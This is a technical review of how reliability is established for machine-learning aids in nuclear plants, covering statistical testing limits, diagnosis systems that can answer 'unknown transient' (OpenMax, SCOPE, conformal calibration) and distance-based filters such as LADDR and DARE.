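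The count of zero depended on some judgement. The first run of 10,000 tests produced 27 late signals, 964 early ones and one apparent failure to shut down. The team repeated that last case 100 times without reproducing the failure and attributed it to the test equipment. They then recalibrated the equipment, removed the noise they had added to the sensor signals and ran all the tests again. In the second run, 45 signals came late and 16 early. Correcting for small inaccuracies in the input and output hardware removed all the late signals and left four early ones, and the team counted no failures. Hardware inaccuracy is a plausible explanation, and the late signals may still have met the system's design requirement, which was looser than the test criterion. But some of that hardware is part of the protection system. If the 45 late signals count as failures, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to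 0.0046.

The realism of the inputs is a larger concern. Three cutsets, all involving lost cooling to the loop's heat exchanger, make up 86% of the demands. The RELAP5 model did not include the equipment on the far side of that heat exchanger, so Chu and colleagues represented these failures by reducing heat transfer to zero over a random period. They tested only at full power, set signals they considered irrelevant to dummy values, and left out large pipe breaks because the system could not respond in time to prevent damage. They acknowledge that the effect of such simplifications on the estimate is hard to quantify.

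Their PRA also shows that an event's share of demands can be very different from its share of risk. A plugged strainer, which cuts the flow of water, accounts for about 3% of the demands. But a plugged strainer combined with safety rods that fail to enter the core is the largest single contributor to the loop's core damage frequency, at 26%. That 26% should not be used directly as a weight for the tested system, because the reactor would not shut down in that sequence whatever signal the system sent. It does show that sampling by frequency can leave few tests for the sequences that contribute most to risk.

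| Demand on the loop's protection system | Share of demands | Expected tests out of 10,000 | 95% upper bound from those tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 cutsets | 99% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Plugged strainer | 2.95% | 295 | 1% |
| Flow control valve closes by mistake | 0.073% | 7 | 35% |

The pooled figure is still fairly informative for this system, because the system compares a handful of readings with fixed limits and uses much the same software whether a strainer or a valve caused the flow to fall. With a neural network, there is much less reason to expect that success on one accident will carry over to another. Engineers may also disagree about the best action to recommend in a complicated accident, whereas a shutdown test has an obvious right answer. The Brookhaven approach would therefore suit an AI aid best if the team sampled each important sequence separately and reported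 a failure probability for each. The method allows this, although the trial produced a single pooled estimate.

### How low a failure probability testing can support

Two software reliability researchers set out the limits of such testing long before the Brookhaven trial. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion of it, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

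R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

Strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours but only a thousand hours of testing are possible, so the observer has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. A good record with earlier products gives modest support at best. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

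They also argue that we can't count on one program to work when a separately written one fails. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is difficult and that the other program is more likely to fail too. Formal proofs help, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real plant.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They argued that testing life-critical software as a black box would take impractically long, and that modelling its internal structure does not remove the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

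Nuclear requirements extend well into this range. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini cited British guidelines that barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand for safety-critical software. A report by STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, quotes a requirement of less than 0.00001 for emergency shutdown. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective on their earlier paper, gives figures for the protection systems of two British plants, Sizewell B and a proposed EPR reactor.

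| Claimed failure probability per demand | Where the figure comes from | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Aid's error rate in the tube rupture example | 149 |
| 0.0001 | Best value allowed for software by the British guidelines | 29,956 |
| 0.00001 | Finnish requirement for emergency shutdown | 299,572 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Sizewell B protection system | about 30 million |
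| 10⁻⁹ | Protection system of the proposed British EPR | about 3 billion |

Littlewood and Strigini say in their later article that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to collect, and that the 1993 paper did not fix it at 0.0001 or 0.00001, as readers often thought. Faster computers have made very long simulated test campaigns feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that this shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment is sound and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. The unexplained shutdown failure at Idaho illustrates the difficulty.

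### Later ways to get more from the evidence

One way to do better is to change the architecture. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels, either of which can prevent the dangerous outcome. Channel A is complex, and its failure probability is estimated by testing. Channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults. The system's failure probability is then at most A's failure probability multiplied by the probability that B has a fault. If A's failure probability is 0.001 and the probability that B has a fault is 0.01, the product is 0.00001, which would take about 300,000 tests to show directly. This works for a shutdown system, where a simple channel can compare a pressure with a limit. It is harder to see what simple and possibly fault-free program could back up the diagnosis of an unusual accident.

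Conservative Bayesian inference still considers a single system, but the analyst states only a limited belief that evidence can justify, rather than a complete prior. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. Suppose an analyst is 50% sure that a system is free of faults. After 2,995 successful tests, the least favourable prior gives an expected failure probability of about 0.00009, compared with 0.00033 from the uniform prior that Brookhaven used. If the analyst is 90% sure, the expected failure probability drops to about 0.000013.

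Few people would claim that a neural network for accident diagnosis might be perfect. An analyst might say instead that its error rate is probably below 1%. The worst-case estimate can then never fall below 1%, however many tests the network passes, because a prior that puts the rate at exactly 1% is consistent with that belief. The method helps most with simple software, which people can reasonably hope is perfect.

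Other methods, designed specifically for learned classifiers, divide the possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often the system will meet each cell in operation and how often the classifier errs there, multiply the two rates, and add up the products. This is the same sum as for average error, with much finer categories and operational frequencies as weights. An analyst could replace those frequencies with risk weights, but for nuclear accidents the cells with the most weight would have no operating data.

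### When the simulator itself is in doubt

Every calculation so far treats a simulated accident as a fair substitute for a real one. Let p_sim be the probability that the aid is wrong on a simulated run of a given sequence, and p_plant the probability that it is wrong when the sequence happens in the plant. Let g be the probability that the aid is right in the simulation but would be wrong in the matching real event, because the simulator has some of the physics, the equipment or the instruments wrong. Then

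p_plant ≤ p_sim + g.

More simulated tests can tighten the estimate of p_sim, but they provide no information about g, because they all share whatever mistakes the simulator makes. With 29,956 successes, an analyst can put p_sim below 0.0001. But if g could be as high as 0.05, the analyst still can't claim an error rate in the plant much below 5%, and the 98% accuracy assumed in the tube rupture example requires an error rate of 2%.

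Training and testing on the same code makes this worse, because the aid may learn quirks of the code that happen to identify an accident. A test on a second, independently written code would expose some of these quirks, though two codes can share a mistaken assumption about how water and steam behave. Comparing the code with measurements from the sequence in question, or from experiments that reproduce its main physical processes, gives better evidence. The comparison has to cover the readings the aid uses, over the period when it uses them. A code can predict the peak fuel temperature well and still get the early pressure trend wrong, and a diagnosis may depend on that trend.

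## Diagnosis systems that can answer "unknown transient"

Developers cannot train an AI aid on every accident, but they can let it answer "unknown transient" and leave those cases to the crew. Nuclear engineers have worked on this since the early 1990s. The hard part is deciding how unfamiliar the readings must be before the aid gives that answer. The aid rejects accidents it could have diagnosed if the limit is too strict, and names the wrong accident if it is too loose.

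### Why an ordinary classifier picks a known accident

Most neural classifiers calculate a score vₖ for each kind of accident in the training set, then turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ).

Suppose an aid is trained to recognize only coolant pipe breaks and steam generator tube ruptures. In a typical pipe break, it scores a pipe break at 9 and a tube rupture at 2, and the softmax formula converts these scores to a pipe break probability of e⁹/(e⁹ + e²), or 99.9%. If a steam line breaks instead, the unfamiliar readings might produce scores of 8 and 1. The aid would again report a pipe break with 99.9% confidence, because softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of −100 and −107 would give the same result. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it discards any sign that neither accident fits.

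A developer could reject every diagnosis with a probability below, say, 90%. That catches readings that fall between two known accidents, but not the steam line break in this example. Training can make the problem worse. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) notes that softmax classifiers widen the region each known fault occupies, so an unknown fault is more likely to fall inside one of those regions.

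### Early "don't know" networks

In *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ or some networks don't know that they don't know*, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) argued that a classifier needs a proximity measure, a number showing how close new readings are to the training data. The multilayer perceptron, the most popular kind of network, has none.

A year later, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, turned to the probabilistic neural network, which does have such a measure. In its standard form, this network stores its training examples xᵢ. For new readings x and an accident k with nₖ examples, it calculates

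fₖ(x) = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the new readings and a stored example, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. An example at a distance of σ adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at five times that distance adds about 0.000004. The network picks the accident with the largest fₖ, but answers "don't know" if the readings have a low probability of matching any of them. The developer has to apply this limit to the raw values. Dividing them by their total would produce probabilities that add up to 1, and the softmax problem would return.

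Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the network on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a 436-megawatt pressurised water reactor. They also combined successive classifications as each transient unfolded, which made the diagnosis more accurate and more consistent. The proximity measure can also help explain a diagnosis, because the crew can see which stored cases the new one resembles.

At first, few other researchers built systems that could answer "unknown transient". In *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, Reifman (1997) reviewed 34 publications, most of which used perceptron-type networks, and repeated the warning about unfamiliar transients. Reifman found only one nuclear paper, by Kim and Bartlett, on how to verify and validate these networks.

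Other groups tried to build the rejection into the system's structure. In *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, Attieh, Gribok and colleagues used 48 runs from the Watts Bar plant's simulator to train a separate network for each of eight accidents. Each network was also trained to reject the other seven. If no network produced close to its expected output, the system would return "don't know". But this training doesn't ensure that the networks will reject an accident outside those eight, and the NRC requires operators to recognise about 36 accidents and transients.

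In *A neural model for transient identification in dynamic processes*, Mol, Martinez and Schirru (2003) used a second network to check each diagnosis one variable at a time, and tested the pair on 15 simulated accidents with noisy data. An earlier system by Ohga and Seki compared its network's diagnosis with the actual state of valves and pumps, which has the advantage of using evidence that was not given to the network. But Attieh and colleagues note that it was slow and that its database grew with every new plant configuration.

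More recent systems often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. It usually rebuilds familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests an unknown transient. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation*, combined an autoencoder with a diagnosis network for accidents that begin while the plant is raising power.

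*Sistema Baseado em Redes Neurais Convolucionais, Recorrentes e Autocodificadoras* (Santos, 2023) compared two ways of using autoencoders on 16 operating states of Angra 2, a Brazilian pressurised water reactor. A single autoencoder trained on 15 of the states accepted nearly all examples of those states but rejected, on average, only 54% of examples from the missing one. The rejection rate ranged from 100% for one kind of blackout to zero for steam line breaks. Training one autoencoder per state worked much better, rejecting 99.25% of examples from other states with short stretches of data and all of them with stretches five times as long.

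The 99.25% includes many easy comparisons. With short stretches of data, the autoencoders for four closely similar accidents missed about a third of the examples from the accident most like their own. Those cases matter most because a classifier is likely to label an unknown accident as the known accident it most resembles. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) apply a similar class-by-class approach to pump vibrations in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*.

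### OpenMax and prototype methods

Bendale and Boult published OpenMax, a method for adding an "unknown" answer to an already trained classifier, in 2016. It is the method that Kim and colleagues used in their experiment with missing steam line breaks. It works on the list of scores that would normally go into softmax:

1. For each known accident, average the score lists of the training examples that the classifier got right.
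2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use each accident's curve to calculate ωₖ, the probability that a genuine example of that accident would lie closer to the average than the new input does.
4. Move that fraction of each score to a new "unknown" score, so that v′ₖ = (1 − ωₖ)vₖ and v₀ = Σₖ ωₖvₖ, and apply softmax to the longer list.

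In the earlier example, the steam line break had scores of 8 and 1. If ω is 0.95 for both known accidents, their scores shrink to 0.4 and 0.05, and "unknown" gets a score of 8.55 and a probability above 99.9%. If ω is 0.3, the aid still reports a pipe break, with 94% confidence. So the method depends on unfamiliar accidents producing unusual score lists, which the classifier's training does not ensure.

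That may be why the results varied so much with which accident was left out. When Kim and colleagues left out tube ruptures or coolant pipe breaks instead of steam line breaks, all three versions of their network caught every test case of the missing accident. OpenMax lowered accuracy on known accidents by at most 1.4 percentage points.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because *Detection of Untrained Class for Accident Diagnosis Model* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) tried many settings for how many distances count as extreme and reported the one with the best average accuracy, including accuracy on the missing accident. The best setting was 50, 30 or 120, depending on which accident was missing. Nobody can tune a system this way for an unforeseen accident. The paper suggests leaving out known accidents one at a time to find a reasonable compromise.

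Prototype methods represent each known accident by a typical point and reject inputs that lie far from all of these points. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* cites two nuclear examples from 2024, one of them for compound faults. Li and colleagues found that the same fault formed separate clusters in different operating modes of a chemical process, so they gave each fault several points instead of one. A reactor that runs at both half and full power may also need several points for each accident.

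All these methods need a threshold, and developers usually set it by trial or by a rule of thumb. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), which diagnoses faults in bearings, rejects an input more than three standard deviations from the nearest known fault. It also rejects an input if the distance to the nearest known fault is more than 0.3 times the distance to the next nearest, a limit chosen by experiment. Such rules may work well, but a plant owner cannot predict from them how often the system will reject an accident it was trained to recognize.

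### How SCOPE scores a transient

Aseeri designed SCOPE, the system in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, to control that rate. It processes a transient in five steps:

1. It takes the last 30 readings from each sensor, or five minutes of data. This window slides forward as new readings arrive.
2. A neural network turns the window into an embedding e, a list of 32 numbers scaled so that its length as a vector is 1.
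3. SCOPE compares e with about 130,000 stored embeddings from the training runs and finds the fifth most similar, e₍₅₎. The window's score is S = (1 − e·e₍₅₎)/2, which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. The score of the whole run is the highest window score.
5. If that score exceeds a threshold, SCOPE rejects the run as unknown and does not reverse the decision later. Otherwise each window votes for the known accident with the nearest prototype, and the majority decides the diagnosis.

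The network learns its embeddings by contrastive training, which pulls windows from the same kind of accident together and pushes others apart. For two windows i and p of the same kind, the training error is

−log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)].

Here z is the embedding after an extra layer that SCOPE uses only in training, a runs over all the other windows in the batch, and τ sets how strongly the error depends on small differences. The error is small when window i is much more similar to p than to windows from other accidents.

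SCOPE's score resembles the proximity measure of the 1990s, but it measures distance between learned embeddings instead of raw readings. This can stop a large but irrelevant change in one instrument from dominating the result. However, the network may learn to ignore readings that do not help separate the known accidents, even if an unknown accident would show up in them.

### Conformal calibration and the 99-run minimum

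SCOPE sets its threshold by conformal calibration. The developer sets aside m runs of known accidents that the network has not trained on, calculates their scores and sorts them. For a target false rejection rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run are equally likely to have come in any order. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, leaving aside ties. SCOPE rejects the run only if its score lands above the threshold, so

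P(rejected | known accident) ≤ (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1) ≤ α.

With 142 calibration runs and a 5% target, k is 136. Seven of the 143 places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false rejection is at most 7/143, or 4.9%. This limit holds for any distribution of scores, even if the network is bad.

The highest finite threshold that can be used is the highest calibration score, which a new known run exceeds with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration runs. Meeting a 1% target requires at least 99 runs. With 98, the probability would be 1/99, slightly above 1%, and only an infinite threshold, which rejects nothing, would keep the guarantee.

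Aseeri calibrates on whole runs because overlapping windows from the same run are too alike to be exchangeable with windows from a new one. Whole runs may also differ systematically, so SCOPE adds a safety margin. It splits the calibration runs in half, sets a threshold on each half and counts the false rejections in the other. It then compares a cautious upper estimate of the false rejection rate with the target and tightens the threshold accordingly. The margin averaged 1.52, which lowered a 5% target to about 3.3%.

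### What SCOPE caught and missed

Aseeri tested SCOPE on NPPAD, the public set of simulated accidents. Aseeri treated four accident families as known: coolant pipe breaks, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks. Half of their runs went to training, 142 to calibration and 143 to testing. All other families were excluded from training and calibration. Five of these had enough runs to measure a detection rate. The results are averages over five repeats with different random seeds.

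| Target for false rejection | Safety margin | Known runs rejected | Unknown runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | no | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5% | yes | 3.8% | 81% |
| 10% | yes | 6.2% | 83% |

At the 1% target, the margin tightened the limit to about 0.66%, which needs about 151 calibration runs. A margin of 2.22, which the paper also mentions, would need about 220. Only 142 runs were available, so the threshold became infinite, and SCOPE met its target but could not detect anything.

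AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown run scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SCOPE's AUROC was 0.884. On the same embeddings, the highest softmax probability reached 0.784 and OpenMax 0.758, though the embeddings were trained to make distances meaningful, which may favour SCOPE. Distance to the nearest prototype reached 0.806. Aseeri chose the nearest-neighbour score after comparing it with the alternatives on the withheld families, so SCOPE's AUROC would probably be a little lower on accidents that played no part in the choice.

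SCOPE's detection rate varied greatly between families. At the 5% target it caught essentially every control rod withdrawal, control rod insertion, load rejection and letdown line break, with a first decision after about five minutes. It caught only 8.8% of moderator dilutions, in which water without boron enters the coolant. The standard deviation across the five repeats was 19.7 percentage points, as it would be if four repeats caught no dilutions and one caught 44%.

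Lowering the threshold would not help much. If the other four families scored nearly perfectly, the overall AUROC of 0.884 implies an AUROC of roughly 0.5 for dilution, which is no better than chance. A lower threshold would then reject known accidents at about the same rate as it caught dilutions.

In another test, Aseeri withheld each of the four known families in turn. SCOPE caught at least 99.8% of the pipe breaks, tube ruptures and feedwater line breaks, but only 36% of the steam line breaks. Steam line breaks were also the accident that the weakest OpenMax version and Santos's shared autoencoder mostly missed. According to Aseeri, this is because steam line breaks produce readings similar to those of the remaining known accidents, especially tube ruptures.

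Before rejecting any runs, SCOPE correctly identified an average of 95.2% of the known test runs across five repeats. Four repeats scored at least 98%, so the fifth scored at most 84%. Those four made no mistakes on the runs they accepted at the 5% target. This is a strong result for the known accidents, but the fifth repeat shows that the same training recipe can sometimes produce a much weaker model.

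### Why slow dilution escapes

The coolant in a pressurised water reactor contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. When water without boron enters, the concentration falls and the chain reaction tends to speed up. If F kilograms of clean water enter each second, mix fully with M kilograms of coolant and displace an equal amount, the concentration after t seconds is

C(t) = C₀ exp(−Ft/M).

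If, for illustration, 5 kilograms of unborated water enter 200,000 kilograms of coolant each second, the boron concentration falls by about 0.75% in a five-minute window. Hotter fuel and coolant also counteract the change by slowing the chain reaction, and an automatic controller may push control rods in. Pressures, temperatures and flows therefore drift only slightly, whereas withdrawing a control rod can change the power within seconds.

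A window from a dilution therefore looks much like steady operation. The training runs probably contain similar windows, from the mildest pipe breaks or the first moments of an accident, so the dilution window has close neighbours and gets a low score. After an hour the boron concentration would have fallen by about 9%, but no single window covers the whole change. Step 4 takes the maximum score and does not add up small signs over time, so a long, slow drift scores no higher than its most unusual five-minute window.

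Physics may be only part of the explanation, and a different scoring rule might do better on dilution. An earlier version of SCOPE's score caught only 13% of letdown line breaks, while the later nearest-neighbour score caught nearly all of them. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings also shows most dilution runs in a region of their own. Aseeri proposes combining short and long windows, adding radiation readings, and checking the plant's balances of mass, energy and reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away). The reactivity check looks the most promising for dilution, because it could reveal control rods compensating for a change that nobody ordered. Radiation readings would probably help more with leaks.

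### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits false rejection, the probability that a known accident scores above the threshold. It cannot limit missed detection, the probability that an unknown accident scores below the threshold, because calibration uses no unknown accidents. A program that rejected 5% of runs at random, without using instrument readings, would satisfy the 5% guarantee but miss 95% of unknown accidents.

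Even for known accidents, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose feedwater line breaks make up a seventh of the known runs, roughly their share in NPPAD. If they accounted for every false rejection, SCOPE could reject 35% of them and still meet an overall target of 5%. Calibrating each family separately would prevent this, but a 1% target would require at least 99 runs per family, or 396 for the four.

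Aseeri states that exchangeability may fail in a real plant. Simulated runs can be near-duplicates or share starting conditions, sensors drift, equipment ages, and operators intervene in ways the simulation did not include. A longer accident also has more windows, and so more chances to cross the threshold. Calibration runs of about an hour provide little evidence about an accident that lasts a day. The safety margin is a rule of thumb with no guarantee of its own. It can absorb mild differences among the calibration runs, but not an arbitrary difference between the simulator and the plant.

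Aseeri therefore presents SCOPE as an addition to existing protection systems. SCOPE would start working after a reactor shutdown or an alarm. Aseeri recommends recalibrating it periodically on recent runs of known accidents that represent the plant.

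## Distance from the training data as a check on numerical predictions

Some AI aids predict a quantity, such as the temperature at the centre of the fuel, instead of naming an accident. They have no list of known accidents to compare a new one with, and they return a plausible-looking number whatever the instruments show. Developers have therefore tried measuring how far each new input lies from the training examples and trusting the prediction less as that distance grows.

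*Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) describes the reasoning in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. A well-trained network usually performs about as well close to a training example as it did in training, but its performance usually gets much worse beyond some distance. The developer has to choose that distance because the theory does not define it.

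Some evidence from nuclear models links larger prediction errors to greater distance from the training data. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) reviews two earlier studies. In one, a network's errors rose as the distribution of the test data moved away from that of the training data. In the other, Gurgen and Dinh compared each test transient with the most similar training transient, after stretching the two in time to line them up, and errors again grew with the distance. However, a trend across many transients does not show whether distance can separate right predictions from wrong ones in individual cases.

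### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance works badly for plant readings. A difference of 10 means something different in degrees and in kilograms per second, and many readings rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the list of new readings, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how strongly the readings vary together. With only two readings, let u and v be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average, and let ρ be their correlation. The formula then becomes

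D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose that in the training data the coolant flow averages 400 kilograms per second with a standard deviation of 50, and the coolant leaves the core at an average of 520 °C with a standard deviation of 20. Coolant that flows more slowly gets hotter, so let the correlation between flow and temperature be −0.9. A new reading of 450 kilograms per second and 500 °C has u = 1 and v = −1, which gives a distance of 1.03. A reading of 450 kilograms per second and 540 °C has u = 1 and v = 1, which gives a distance of 4.47. In both readings, flow and temperature are each one standard deviation from their averages, so separate limits on flow and temperature would accept both. But fast flow with hot coolant hardly ever occurred in the training data, and it may indicate a broken sensor or an accident that the data don't include.

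The main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance is that it treats the training data as a single elliptical cloud and measures from its centre. If a developer trains a network on data from half power and full power, the readings form two clusters. A reading midway between them could have a distance of zero even though no training example is near it.

### LADDR and the extrapolation diameter

Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, avoid this problem by measuring distance to individual training examples. Their method is called LADDR, for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. It gives a prediction a score of 1 if it coincides with a training example, and the score decays exponentially with distance:

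L = exp(−2D).

D has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, but the user replaces the covariance matrix with a chosen decay rate for each variable. The user sets these rates through the extrapolation diameter γ, which is the width of the region around a training example where the score stays above 20%. For a single variable, with a training example at x and a new value x′, the score works out as

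L = 0.2^(2|x′ − x|/γ).

In an example from the paper, a variable runs from 0 to 1, a training example lies at 0.5 and γ is 0.36. The score falls to 20% at 0.32 and 0.68. If the user accepts only predictions that score at least 0.5, the new value must lie within about 0.08 of the example.

LADDR can also treat the network's prediction as one of the variables. A high score then requires a training example with similar inputs and a similar answer. If the inputs are familiar but the predicted temperature is far from the stored temperatures, the score is low. So LADDR partly checks the network against stored simulator results, which is sensible but different from detecting an unfamiliar accident.

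Chen and colleagues define two measures of how well the filter works:

- Peril is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.
- Degradation is the share of right predictions that the filter rejects.

Larger diameters lower degradation and raise peril. When Chen and colleagues tuned LADDR on the training transients to bring peril to zero, degradation was 10.5%. When they tuned it to bring degradation to zero, peril was 11.6%. The two settings used the same diameters for the two inputs and differed only in the diameter for the predicted temperature. This suggests that LADDR's results depended heavily on the comparison with stored answers.

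### The loss-of-flow test

The test used a network to estimate the peak fuel temperature during the simulated pump slowdown in the sodium-cooled EBR-II reactor described earlier. Its inputs are the total flow through the core and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core where hot sodium collects. An estimate counts as right if it is within 10 °C of the simulated value.

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,024 transients in which the pump's final speed was between 51.6% and 100% of normal. They used 10% of these data to train the network and to supply LADDR's stored examples, and tested on the other 90%. They also tested on 250 more severe transients, in which the pump's final speed was between 0% and 38.7% of normal. Neither the network nor LADDR had any examples from the severe set.

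| Predictions | Milder transients, similar to training | More severe transients |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Right but rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong and rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Wrong but accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |

On the severe transients, LADDR accepted 400 of the 3,887 wrong predictions, or about 10%. The peril of 5.5% is lower because it is the same 400 errors divided by all the accepted predictions, most of which were right. An operator can use peril to judge how far to trust an accepted prediction, but it depends on the network's error rate as well as on LADDR. If the network made twice as many errors on the severe transients, and LADDR still accepted the same shares of right and wrong predictions, peril would rise to about 15.5%.

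LADDR missed a larger share of the errors on the milder transients, 13.5%. Those transients lie close to the stored examples, so even a wrong prediction can get a high score.

Chen and colleagues deliberately used a poor network because they wanted to test the filter rather than the network. About a quarter of the network's predictions were wrong in each set. A better network would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to catch, since comparison with stored answers reveals a large error more easily than one that just exceeds the tolerance. The 10% result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a network that someone would want to install.

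The test also involved only three variables, counting the predicted temperature, and Chen and colleagues note that training sets often have ten or more. If it takes 20 examples to cover the range of one variable, a full grid needs 20³ = 8,000 examples for three variables and about 10 trillion for ten. Plant readings move together, so a real training set would need far fewer, but the distance to the nearest example will still tend to grow as variables are added. The user would then have to use larger diameters or reject most predictions.

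### DARE and the estimated chance of success

Chen, Bao and Dinh (2024), in *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, continued this line of work in a reliability engineering journal. Idaho National Laboratory describes LADDR's successor in an appendix to a longer report, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. The successor is called DARE, for Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation, and it turns distance into an estimated probability that a prediction is right:

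r = Q × (1/N) Σ Kᵢ.

Kᵢ is the closeness of the new case to the i-th of N nearby training examples. By default it decays exponentially with distance, as in LADDR, but the user can choose other curves. Because the check averages over several examples, one stray training point isn't enough to justify a prediction. Q is the network's accuracy on data like its training data.

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.9 and the three nearest examples have closeness scores of 0.72, 0.62 and 0.45. The average score is about 0.60, and multiplying it by the accuracy gives an r of about 0.54, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the prediction. If the third example were further away and scored 0.2, r would be about 0.46 and the filter would reject the prediction.

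The reasoning behind the formula is fairly clear when the new case coincides with training examples, because the chance of success should then be about the same as in training, which is Q. But r falls to zero when no example is near, even though a lack of evidence for a prediction does not make it certain to be wrong.

Shorthill and colleagues tested DARE on the same kind of pump slowdown in EBR-II. They trained a network on 125 transients and tested it on three sets of 255, with 2,000 time steps in each transient. One set resembled the training data, one reached higher fuel temperatures (up to 728 °C, compared with 698 °C in training) and one stayed colder. They set Q to 1, so r measured only closeness to the training data, not the network's accuracy.

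With the wider setting for how far a training example's influence extends, DARE accepted no wrong predictions in any of the three sets. It rejected 10.8% of the right predictions in the familiar set and 46% in the colder one. The reported figure for the hotter set is 68.4%, but it was calculated as if every rejected prediction were right. The network without DARE reportedly made 108,590 wrong predictions in that set, so the share of right predictions rejected was nearer 60%. For the colder set, one table gives the network without DARE a perfect score, but another lists 121,195 errors.

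Accepting no errors is a better result than LADDR's, but each transient's 2,000 time steps cover only 200 seconds, so neighbouring predictions are nearly identical. If each transient counts as one test, 255 transients without an accepted error give a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the chance that a similar transient contains an accepted error. The result also depends on the settings. Shorthill and colleagues tuned the lengths on the training transients to accept as many right predictions as possible without accepting any wrong ones, and the peril on the familiar test set was then 2%. They recommend using shorter lengths than the tuned ones to leave a margin.

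The hotter set also shows that r is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. DARE rejected 348,923 predictions there because r was below 0.5, yet about 69% of them were right. Halving the chosen lengths would lower r further without changing the network's chance of being right. Rejecting so many good predictions may be acceptable for a filter, but the mismatch is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use r as a success probability in a PRA.

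Shorthill and colleagues considered two ways to get from r to an overall reliability. The first uses an equipment formula in which the chance of survival falls with each use. It gave erratic results and implied that software wears out. The second multiplies Q by the average closeness of the inputs the network is likely to receive. They call this method incomplete, and it requires a forecast of those inputs. Basing that forecast on the training data means assuming there is no distribution shift.

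### Drifting sensors and other limits

Shorthill and colleagues also tested the effect of sensor drift by adding 0.1 °C per second to the upper plenum temperature, first during steady operation and then during a loss of flow. DARE rejected every prediction that the drift pushed outside the 10 °C tolerance. During the loss of flow, it rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, but also 376 of the 691 right ones.

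This is encouraging for drift that moves the readings away from the training data. But DARE evaluates each moment separately, without using the sensor's earlier readings. If a drifted temperature, together with the current flow, happens to match a state from another training transient, the network would give the answer for that other transient. That answer would match the stored examples, so DARE would accept it. The test covered one sensor drifting in one direction, so it provides little evidence about how often this would happen.

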